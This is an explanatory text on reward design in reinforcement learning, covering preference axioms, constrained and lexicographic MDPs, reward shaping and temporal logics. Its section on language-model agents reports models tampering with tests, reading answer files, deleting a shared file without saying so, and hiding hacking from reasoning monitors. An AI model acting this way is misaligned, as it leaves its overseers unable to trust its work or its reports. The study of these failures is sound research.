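The coin toss between staying and foraging is best, staying is second and foraging is worst. This ranking breaks independence, which requires the coin toss to be worse than staying for certain because foraging is worse than staying. It also breaks continuity, which requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. Any mixture of the coin toss and certain foraging exceeds the budget and is therefore worse than staying. The target of succeeding at least 95% of the time causes the same kind of problem.

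A designer might include the risk in the reward, with 1 for a meal and a penalty of λ for an attack. Foraging is then worth 1 − 0.1λ. If λ is below 10, the animal should always forage, and if it is above 10, never. At exactly 10, every policy ties, including the one that always exceeds the budget. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) shows that this problem is general. When the best policy has to randomise, the right penalties make it optimal, but they also make infinitely many other policies optimal, and these need not meet the constraints. The best policy can also depend on where runs tend to start, because runs that start somewhere safe leave more of the budget for the others.

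Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained MDPs do not always respect their notion of a goal, while Hamidi and Deacon consider such goals normal for living things. The hidden coin is a good argument against the animal's budget. Once the coin has come up "forage", the animal faces a 10% risk, and the safe day it might have had doesn't make the trip safer. A budget for expected risk makes more sense for a company with thousands of delivery robots, which may care how many accidents happen but not which robots have them. Budgets for things the agent can count during a run, such as fuel, are easier to handle because the state can record how much is left.

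Independence also conflicts with the Allais paradox, which Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. The second pair is the first pair with an 89% chance of £1 million in each option replaced by an 89% chance of nothing, so independence requires the same choice in both cases.

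An agent that maximises the expected square root of its total reward is cautious, yet it meets the first four axioms, including independence. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan therefore go too far when they conclude that independence excludes risk-sensitive goals. The agent breaks only the fifth axiom, and keeping a record of the total reward so far is enough to fix that. Bowling and colleagues answer the general objection that humans are irrational by saying that expressing a goal is different from how people behave when they pursue it. That reply helps if people who make the Allais choices regard them as mistakes, but many defend them on reflection.

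How much the independence axiom rules out also depends on which kinds of chance it covers. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the axioms only to randomness in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. Under this narrower reading, the bonus that many algorithms give an agent for varying its actions can follow from the axioms instead of violating them.

### Safety before everything else

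Giving safety strict priority breaks continuity, because no gamble that includes a catastrophe can then be exactly as good as a safe but mediocre outcome. In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that if one drops continuity and keeps the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, utility becomes a list of numbers. Lists are ordered like words in a dictionary, by the first entry that differs. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to sequences of decisions, where each transition has a list of rewards, and call the result a lexicographic MDP.

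Lexicographic MDPs are much closer to ordinary MDPs than constrained MDPs are. With suitable discounting, a lexicographic MDP has a single stationary deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, whereas a constrained MDP may require random choices and a different policy for each distribution of starting states. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to the independence axiom, which lexicographic MDPs satisfy. In their four-step example, the agent gives up a high reward when the route to it is riskier than the alternative, and pursues it when both routes are equally risky.

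But strict priority is rarely what people want. Someone who drives to a shop accepts a tiny risk of death for a minor convenience. If driving adds any risk, a taxi that puts safety strictly first should stay parked. Lower priorities count only when the options are exactly equally risky, which will seldom happen if the agent has to estimate the risks. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals which allow no trade-offs may be less common in practice.

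### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

The axioms concern what a reward can describe, whereas *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) concerns what maximising reward can produce. Its hypothesis is that an agent could acquire every ability we associate with intelligence because each one helps it collect more reward. In an example quoted in *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), an agent earns a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and perhaps found a company.

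This is a plausible account of how a simple reward could lead to wide-ranging abilities, but it doesn't help anyone choose the reward. An agent that founds a company to collect pebbles is intelligent, but it does nothing people need. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligent machine that uses up all available resources to make paperclips.

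Vamplew and colleagues argue that agents should have several separate rewards. Silver and colleagues regard problems with several objectives as special cases of maximising a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is itself the special case, in which the number of rewards is 1. This is true, but an agent with several rewards still needs a rule for choosing between them. If the rule meets the first four axioms, a single number would be enough, given enough memory. If it doesn't, the designer has to justify breaking an axiom.

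Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is also inconclusive. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, and the importance of each changes with circumstances. But they accept that evolution optimises for one thing, reproductive fitness, and that an agent with a single reward could in principle develop several drives of its own, though they think it more practical to build them in.

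Their practical arguments are stronger, and apply even to goals that meet all five axioms. An agent that learns separately about travel time, energy and safety can adapt almost immediately when priorities change, while an agent that has only seen the weighted sum must relearn. After an accident, separate estimates help investigators identify the trade-off that led to it. They also let people other than the engineers choose the trade-off, which matters because the engineers of a self-driving car are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers.

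### Reward as a language

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want to keep reward but ask researchers to be open to other languages for goals. Abel and Ho extend the comparison with language by distinguishing a goal's syntax (its form and the rules for combining its parts) from its semantics (what it means). On this view, rewards are syntax, and a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Rewards gain a meaning once there is a rule for combining them, usually the expected discounted sum, and that meaning is a preference over policies. Doubling every reward doesn't change the preference, so the original and doubled reward functions mean the same thing.

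Other changes to a reward function that look harmless can change the task it specifies. Suppose a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours also rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. She can collect reward forever by alternating slow and fast days. To preserve the original goal, she needs a matching penalty for getting slower.

The distinction also helps explain why agents need goals as well as behaviour. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows two routes to a large cheese: the best one via a small blue cheese and the best one via a small pink cheese. If the rat averages the routes, it may walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones, but if it combines the two goals before planning a route, it can get all three.

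Markov rewards are limited in what they can express, but they suit dynamic programming because they give utility the form u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Earlier events don't change the ranking of continuations, so an algorithm can work out the best one from each state once and reuse it for every history that leads there. Abel and Ho suggest that researchers have arguably chosen the rules for combining rewards to keep this computation simple. The simpler computation is a good reason for designers to add some memory to the petrol-station car's state and keep using a Markov reward.

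## Why do designers write the wrong reward even when a right one exists?

Designers usually reward something that they can measure and that normally goes along with success. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes. Its designer wants a clean office, and cleaning up messes normally produces one, but the robot can also earn reward by making messes and then cleaning them up. If staff leave 3 messes a day and each cleanup earns 1 point, a robot that cleans them all earns 3 points a day. A robot that also tips a bin onto the floor 20 times, sweeping up after each, earns 23.

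Researchers call such a stand-in for the real goal a proxy. Reward hacking means scoring high on the proxy through behaviour the designer did not want. A proxy can work well for a long time. If the robot's arm is too weak to tip over a bin, or its learning algorithm never tries to, more reward means a cleaner office, and the designer has good reason to trust the reward. With a stronger arm or a better algorithm, the robot can then start tipping over bins to earn more reward, which makes the office dirtier.

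A better reward is easy to find in this case. The designer could subtract 1 at every step for each mess on the floor, so that making a mess would only lower the robot's reward. But the designer also needs a way to count the messes, and if the count depends on what the robot's camera detects, the robot can get a perfect score by covering the camera.

### Bonuses for progress

Extra rewards meant to speed up learning are another source of error. In the 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination, with a bonus for getting closer. It learned to ride in small circles near the start because it earned the bonus each time it moved towards the destination and wasn't penalised for moving away.

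The same thing can happen in a corridor. A robot stands three steps from a goal and earns 1 for reaching it, which ends the run. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, walking straight there returns 0.9² = 0.81. Now the designer adds 0.5 for every step towards the goal, which raises that return to 0.81 + 0.5(1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 2.17. But a robot that steps forward and back forever collects 0.5 for each forward step and returns 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, so a robot that maximises this reward never reaches the goal.

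Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a more promising state generally earns a bonus, and moving back costs the robot what it gained, adjusted for the discount. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to

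[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, as does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. These terms cancel, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards 0 as the run goes on, which leaves −Φ(s₀) whatever the robot did. (If the run can end, the final state must have a potential of 0.) Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

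Suppose the potential in the corridor is −0.5 times the number of steps left, making it −1.5 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward then gives a reward of 0.6, and stepping back gives a reward of −0.35.

| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With 0.5 per step forward | With the potential-based bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walks straight to the goal | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.31 |
| Steps forward and back forever | 0 | 2.63 | 1.5 |
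| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The potential-based bonus adds 1.5 to every row. Standing still earns 0.15 per step, which is harmless despite looking like a mistake, because it also adds up to 1.5.

Ng, Harada and Russell also prove the converse: for any bonus on transitions that lacks this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which adding the bonus makes a wrong policy optimal. A designer who doesn't know the environment in detail therefore can't safely use any other kind of bonus. But a bonus of this form keeps the same policies optimal even when the original reward is wrong. If the office robot gets a reward of 1 per mess cleaned, it can earn more by tipping over bins and cleaning up after itself, and the bonus may just help it learn to do so sooner.

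### Prices that nobody chose

Driving has no single goal, such as reaching the end of a corridor. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers rewards for self-driving cars, which have to combine conflicting objectives and suit different regions, weather and kinds of road. It concludes that researchers put too little effort into designing these rewards. Most designers use a weighted sum, in which the weights determine how much of one objective is worth giving up for more of another.

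*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple way to check a reward function by calculating how much risk it makes worthwhile. Suppose a completed trip earns 10, a crash loses 100 and staying parked earns 0. If the probability of a crash is p, driving has an expected reward of 10(1 − p) − 100p, which is positive whenever p is below 1/11. Driving therefore scores higher than parking even for a car that crashes on one trip in twelve. A penalty ten times the reward may have sounded severe to the designer, but to keep the car parked unless it crashes less than once in 100,000 trips, the penalty would have to be about a million.

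This is one of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues applied to published driving rewards. Another tests whether the reward ranks a crash, standing still and a successful trip in the order that people would. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each second of delay and 50 for a crash, which ends the run. Without discounting, a car that waits two minutes behind a broken-down lorry loses 120, so it would score higher by crashing at once. Four more checks cover unsafe progress bonuses, loopholes, and considerations that the reward omits or counts twice. The last two concern how the designers arrived at the reward and whether they described it fully.

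Knox and colleagues found flaws in nearly all the reward functions for autonomous driving that they checked. A reward that fails a check misdescribes the task, but the car trained on it will often have driven tolerably, because its designers kept changing the reward until it did.

### Tuning until it works

For eight of the publications, the authors told Knox and colleagues how they had designed the reward. In each case, they had started with a weighted sum and then changed the weights or terms by trial and error until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. The sample is small and covers only driving research, but Knox and colleagues suspect from conversations with other researchers that the practice is widespread.

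They also examined ten papers closely, and only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, rules for ending a run and time step length. These details can change the task. With a penalty of 1 per time step, for example, halving the step length doubles the total penalty for a minute's delay but leaves the penalty for a crash unchanged.

A designer working by trial and error chooses a reward that gives good results with one algorithm, one set of training settings and whatever situations they happened to test. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed through computer experiments that designers can overfit a reward to a learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works less well with others. They then observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions and found overfitting there too.

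The experts also tended to judge how good each state and action was on its own, although the algorithm maximises a sum over the whole run. Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the run, and 0.5 for each step spent on the square beside it, because being there seems about half as good. With γ at 0.9, a robot that waits beside the goal forever collects 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, compared with 1 for entering it.

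This is stronger evidence about the cause of bad rewards than the survey of driving papers, because the researchers saw the mistakes happen. But experiments on simple tasks don't show how often a company with a large testing budget would make the same mistakes without catching them.

### How good does a proxy have to be?

A designer who knows that a proxy is imperfect may still hope that more of it never means less of the real thing. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this hope into a definition. Let V be the expected return under the true reward and Ṽ the expected return under the proxy. The proxy is unhackable if there are no two policies π and π′ for which

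Ṽ(π′) > Ṽ(π) but V(π′) < V(π)

Few proxies meet this standard, even when they look harmless. Suppose a robot can spend each hour cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the hall or doing nothing. An hour of cleaning either room earns a true reward of 1, but the designer forgot the hall, so the proxy counts only the kitchen. If the robot divides its time equally between the two rooms, it scores 0.5 per hour on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. If it instead spends 60% of its time in the kitchen and the rest doing nothing, it scores 0.6 on both, so the change raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

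The general reason is that a return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. An agent that may choose at random can shift a little of its time from any action to any other. If two rewards give these shifts different relative values, some combination of shifts raises one return and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks them all equal.

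The result is more encouraging for deterministic policies, for which useful unhackable proxies always exist. If the robot must do the same thing every hour, the kitchen reward is one such proxy. It ranks the kitchen above the hall, which is no better under the true reward, and above doing nothing, which is worse. But many algorithms learn by gradually changing the probabilities of actions, so the result for random policies is the one that applies during training.

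The definition is also stricter than most designers need, because it forbids any bad pair of policies, including pairs that training would never compare. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a weaker definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts the proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The kitchen reward is not hackable by this definition. A reference robot that picks its activity at random each hour earns an average true reward of 2/3, while the robot that maximises the proxy always cleans the kitchen and earns 1. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the rewards it repairs with feedback are not hackable in this weaker sense.

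### Cheating by language-model agents

Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for writing correct code, and a model can also pass by tampering with them.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures how often agents from 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates at the high end of the range, with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

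Gray Swan counts several things as cheating, including interfering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The cheating rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, but the plausible range runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain. The gap between them and the worst is much too large to be due to chance.

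Cheating rates also depend on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's own files. Explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still cheated under the harshest instructions, and four cheated more when told not to.

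Agents that work together can learn cheating from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those who then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when the record labelled the cheat as rejected, most agents copied it. A designer who catches a cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it may therefore see more cheating.

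These tests measure what finished models do, and they can't trace a particular cheat to a particular training reward. A small training run at Google comes closer to showing how a reward affects cheating. Modern models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in this run a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to that reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

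The last two figures are percentages of the hacks, so 36.4% is not the share of tasks on which the model cheated. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the beginning, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept discussing its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty likely caused the increase in unmentioned hacks.

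OpenAI had found much the same when it penalised suspicious reasoning on purpose. According to its paper *CoT Monitoring*, agents behaved better at first, but with too much training they kept hacking and hid their intentions. Hidden intentions also make cheating harder to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in agents' reasoning and actions, and treats the cheating rates it finds as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

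### Is this just an engineering problem?

Some of these are clearly ordinary design errors that engineers can find and fix. Potential-based bonuses provably prevent an agent from collecting extra reward by going in a loop, and engineers can calculate the risk that a driving reward tolerates with one line of algebra. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of trajectories, which could catch a driving reward that ranks crashing above waiting. Giving the work to a language model looks less promising, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' detailed descriptions helped little.

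Software can also search for situations in which a reward fails. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tested such a search on driving rewards. The search led to better rewards than picking test situations at random or picking those that looked difficult. In one case, the flawed reward led to a crash on a road with only two other cars. However, the designers in this experiment were simulated and always answered according to a known true reward. Real designers may not recognise the right correction when they see the crash.

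*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes instead that some flaws will remain. Its agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. If those situations contained only grass and dirt, the reward is no evidence about lava, so the agent plans cautiously around it. The paper's experiments suggest that this approach reduces the harm from badly specified rewards.

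Cheating rates have fallen too. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. This is good evidence that developers can reduce reward hacking, though we can't tell from the tests whether they did it with better rewards or other training. If even a 0.8% rate held outside the tests, there would be 8,000 cheating runs in every million.

Careful engineering has not been shown to make a proxy safe however hard an agent optimises it. Skalse and colleagues' theorem rules out a general guarantee for proxies that differ from the true reward, and most practical repairs deal with failures that somebody already knew to look for. These repairs also depend on some description of the task besides the reward. An engineer can calculate from the reward that a car would accept one crash in twelve trips, but can call that a flaw only by comparing it with a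 separate statement of how much risk is acceptable.

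## What can temporal logic say about a task?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets a designer describe a task as a statement that is either true or false of a whole run. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs, for example to prove that a program never freezes or that it answers every request. In reinforcement learning, LTL can provide the description of the task, separate from the reward, that an engineer needs to find flaws in the reward.

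### Propositions and operators

Formulas are built from basic propositions, which are true or false at each moment. For the petrol-station car, let p be "the car is at the station". A labelling function, L, gives the set of propositions that are true in each state, so L(s₀) is empty and L(s₁) = {p}. If the car visits the station only once, on its first move, it passes through s₀, s₁, s₀, s₀ and so on, so p is false, then true, then false forever. Whether a formula holds depends only on this sequence of true and false values. For propositions about actions, such as playing a high note, the function labels transitions instead of states.

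Designers combine propositions using the usual symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and four temporal operators. In this table, q is "the tank is low".

| Operator | Example | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next | X p | The car is at the station one step from now. |
| Always | G ¬p | The car is not at the station now or at any later step. |
| Eventually | F p | The car is at the station now or at some later step. |
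| Until | (¬p) U q | The tank is low now or at some later step, and the car stays away from the station before then. |

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) translates three standard test problems into linear temporal logic (LTL). Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving a car to the top of a hill is F goal, and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is F G up. F G up means that from some moment on the pendulum is always up. Reversing the operators gives G F up, which means that at every moment, the pendulum will be up at some later moment. A pendulum that spins forever satisfies G F up but not F G up.

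LTL can also express tasks that no Markov reward can. "Always move in the same direction" is (G left) ∨ (G right) ∨ (G up) ∨ (G down). For the robot that must play different notes in two rooms, the formula is G(high → X ¬high) ∧ G(¬high → X high).

Visiting the petrol station exactly once is

(¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p)

The first part, (¬p) U, means that the car stays away from the station until the condition in the second pair of brackets is true. That condition requires the car to be at the station (p) and, from the next step on (X), never to be there again (G ¬p). A car that never visits the station fails because "until" requires the condition to come true at some point. A car that shuttles back and forth fails because it returns after its first visit. A car that visits once satisfies the formula, whenever the visit happens.

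### Satisfaction probability

Where chance is involved, the agent's objective is the satisfaction probability, the probability that a run of its policy makes the formula true:

V(π) = P(L(τ) ⊨ φ)

Here φ is the formula, L(τ) is the labelled trajectory and ⊨ means "satisfies". Every stationary policy satisfies the petrol-station formula with probability 0, while a policy with one bit of memory can satisfy it with probability 1. The objective therefore distinguishes the right policy from the wrong ones, which no Markov reward can do.

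The probability of satisfying an LTL formula is still the expected value of a single number, which is 1 for a run that satisfies the formula and 0 for any other. LTL therefore can't express the target of succeeding at least 95% of the time either. Its advantage over a Markov reward is that the number can depend on the whole run.

### What a finite run can settle

An agent sees only finitely many steps, so it matters whether finitely many steps are enough to tell success from failure. Manna and Pnueli sorted LTL formulas into seven classes, and Yang and colleagues rely on three. A guarantee formula requires something to happen eventually, and once it has, nothing later can undo the success. A safety formula requires something to hold always, and any failure shows up after finitely many steps. A formula is finitary if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it is satisfied.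 The finitary formulas are exactly those that are both guarantee and safety formulas.

| Task | Formula | Can finitely many steps prove success? | Can they prove failure? | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay up for two steps | up ∧ X up | Yes | Yes | Finitary |
| Reach the goal | F goal | Yes | No | Guarantee |
| Keep the pole up | G up | No | Yes | Safety |
| Visit the station exactly once | (¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p) | No | Only if the car is there a second time | None of these |
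| Swing up and stay up | F G up | No | No | None of these |

Adding a deadline to a guarantee formula, as in "reach the goal within 100 steps", makes it finitary. This can be worth doing because Yang and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, only finitary formulas allow a PAC guarantee.

### Runs that end, and runs that don't

Training runs usually end, and finite-trace LTL (LTLf) is designed for finite runs. It uses the same symbols as ordinary LTL, but "always" means until the last step and "eventually" means by the last step. This can make formulas much shorter. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues describe a philosopher who, if she decides to eat her ice cream, must do so before it melts. If the run ends when the ice cream melts, G(wants → F eats) is enough. In ordinary LTL, the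 designer must also define a proposition for "melted" and specify that the ice cream eventually melts, that it stays melted, and that she eats it first.

But some formulas change meaning on a finite run. F G up becomes true whenever the pendulum is up at the last step, so a spinning pendulum that happens to pass the top at that moment counts as a success. The petrol-station formula also goes wrong if the car arrives at the last step, because X requires a next step. LTLf also has a weak version of "next" that doesn't require one.

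*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) shows how to apply finite-trace formulas to infinite runs. Requiring every finite prefix of a run to satisfy the formula gives a safety property, and requiring at least one prefix to satisfy it gives a guarantee property.

Endless runs cause a different problem for ordinary LTL. A robot that falls about once in 1,000 steps is certain to fall eventually, so its probability of satisfying G up ("always up") is 0, the same as for a robot that falls once in 10 steps. Geometric LTL, which Michael Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, gives operators random time limits. Suppose the limit on "always" has a 1% chance of expiring after each step. The robot that rarely falls then has about a 91% chance of staying up until the limit expires, and the other has about an 8% chance.

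Littman and colleagues wanted specifications that carry over from one environment to another. "Stay up until the limit expires" means the same thing in every environment, whereas the right size for a penalty depends on how likely falls are and what else earns reward. The designer still has to choose sensible limits. With the same 1% chance of expiry at each step, a robot whose goal is 500 steps away would reach it before the limit expired in less than 1% of attempts.

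### Formulas with a margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes measured quantities, such as distances and speeds. Its operators can have fixed time limits, such as "within 60 seconds". It also gives each run a margin, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) defines the margin of "value above threshold" as the value minus the threshold, the margin of "and" as the smaller of the two margins it combines, and the margin of "or" as the larger. "Always" therefore takes the smallest margin over time and "eventually" the largest.

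Suppose a robot must always stay more than 2 m from obstacles and eventually get within 0.5 m of its goal:

G(obstacle distance > 2) ∧ F(goal distance < 0.5)

If the robot comes no closer than 2.3 m to any obstacle, the obstacle requirement has a margin of 2.3 − 2 = 0.3. If it gets within 0.4 m of the goal, the goal requirement has a margin of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The score for the whole formula is the smaller margin, 0.1. Getting closer to the goal would raise the score, but staying farther from obstacles wouldn't. If the robot had come within 1.9 m of an obstacle, the score would be −0.1 or lower, however close it got to the goal.

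Taking the smaller margin is awkward when the units differ, because the choice of units can decide which requirement the robot tries to improve on. Suppose the robot must also keep to a speed limit, and its top speed is 1 km/h below that limit. In kilometres per hour the speed margin is 1, so the obstacle margin of 0.3 is smaller. In metres per second the speed margin is 0.28, which is smaller than the obstacle margin.

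In the middle of a run, the final margin is unknown, but one can often bound it. If the closest the robot has come so far is 2.3 m to an obstacle and 1.2 m to the goal, the obstacle margin can't end above 0.3 and the goal margin can't end below −0.7. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use such bounds to detect events during training.

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, put everything on a scale from 0 to 1. In their version of the pole-balancing task, "balanced" has the value

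(0.209 − |angle|) / 0.209

or 0 if the pole leans further than 0.209 radians (about 12 degrees). A lean of 0.05 radians scores 0.76, and G balanced takes the lowest value during the run. They turned such formulas into rewards and compared them with ordinary true-or-false formulas in 12 simulated environments. Agents completed more of the task with graded formulas in 11 of the 12. The largest difference was for a two-jointed arm that has to swing upwards, at 94.8% against 4.8%. The exception was a small grid world called Frozen Lake, at 59.0% against 62.2%.

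This is good evidence that graded feedback helps agents learn, though the comparison somewhat favoured it. In the pole-balancing task, at least, the measure of task completion was an average of the same graded quantities. The hand-written rewards did better than the graded formulas in nine of the 12 environments, so the experiment doesn't show that formulas are easier to learn from than a well-designed reward.

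### Who defines the propositions?

The propositions in an LTL formula have to be defined outside the logic, and a definition that looks obvious can be wrong. If p means "the car is at the petrol station" and the station has no way out, p stays true once the car arrives, so no run can satisfy (¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p). The formula works with or without a road back if p instead means "the car has just arrived at the station".

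The program also has to detect whether each proposition is true. An office robot that must satisfy G ¬mess can still succeed by covering its camera, so a formula does not prevent this kind of reward hacking.

Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, criticise the common practice of treating the labelling function as a black box, which invites mistakes and makes formulas harder to interpret and reuse. They use a first-order extension of finite-trace LTL, in which conditions on the data are part of the formula. A warehouse robot's condition for picking up a box might be

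(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10

meaning that the robot is within distance r of the box's position, the box has the right ID, and it weighs less than 10 units. A general-purpose solver evaluates the condition, so nobody has to write a new piece of code for each proposition. The full logic is too expressive for a program to handle every formula, so Olivieri and colleagues identify a more manageable part of it. The robot still needs an accurate value for the weight, which no logic can provide.

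### What formulas leave out

An ordinary LTL formula is either true or false of each run. A robot that keeps the pole up for a million steps and then drops it violates G up, just like one that drops it immediately. F goal is equally true of a robot that arrives in ten steps and one that takes ten thousand, wastes energy and scratches the walls. The designer can add requirements such as G ¬collision or a limit on energy use, but a true-or-false formula can't express a general preference for using less energy.

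LTL also can't express "always be able to return to the start", because its formulas describe one run at a time. Branching-time logics, which have operators for "on some possible path", can express it.

Other ways of stating an objective have gaps too. Subramani and colleagues checked all 289 ordered pairs of their 17 formalisms to see whether one could express every policy ranking that the other could, in every environment. They found five formalisms that can each express a task that the other four cannot.

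| Formalism | What it ranks policies by | Example of a task it can't express |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LTL | Satisfaction probability | Best, second best and worst among three deterministic policies in an environment without chance |
| Reward machines | Expected discounted return, with rewards that depend on a finite memory | "Never fall into the fire", where any constant risk counts as complete failure |
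| Limit-average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Reach the goal early rather than late, then stay there |
| Regularised RL | Expected discounted return, adjusted at each step by a function of the policy's action probabilities | Play different notes in the two rooms |
| Outer nonlinear rewards | A function of the expected return, such as 1 if it reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise | Make playing rock, paper and scissors equally often the only best policy |

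Regularised RL fails at the two-room task for the same reason Markov rewards do. Its adjustment in one room doesn't depend on what the robot does in the other. In rock, paper, scissors, the expected return is a weighted average of three rewards. Whatever those rewards are, some unequal mixtures have the same expected return as the equal one, so a function of the expected return has to treat these mixtures and the equal one alike.

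Subramani and colleagues advise choosing a formalism to suit the task. Their comparison covers only stationary policies, so it leaves out the petrol-station task and others that need memory. It also doesn't measure how hard each formalism is to optimise. That difficulty may matter more to a designer than whether a formalism can express tasks that arise only in specially built environments.

### How people misread formulas

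*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how people misunderstand LTL. The team began the work after two of them heard a roboticist introduce LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. They tested students on a logic course and researchers who already knew LTL. When translating English into formulas, two groups of students got 47% of their answers wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. Translating formulas into English was easier. The student groups got 23% and 24% wrong, and the researchers got 15% wrong.

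The most common mistake when writing formulas was leaving out an "always". When reading them, many people forgot that "until" requires its second part to come true. Half of one student group and nine of the 11 students in the other made this mistake. Someone who reads the petrol-station formula this way will think a car that never leaves home has done the task.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested the petrol-station task, worded as "Red is on exactly once". Fourteen people wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which means that red is on at some point and never again. The formula allows red to be on earlier too, so a car that visits the station five times and then never returns would satisfy it. Four of the 14 belonged to a group of 24 people recruited through a research symposium on finite-trace logics. Probably only about ten of the 24 saw this question, because each person got two of the five writing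 questions. The group got 34% of its written formulas wrong overall, though some members were in a hurry.

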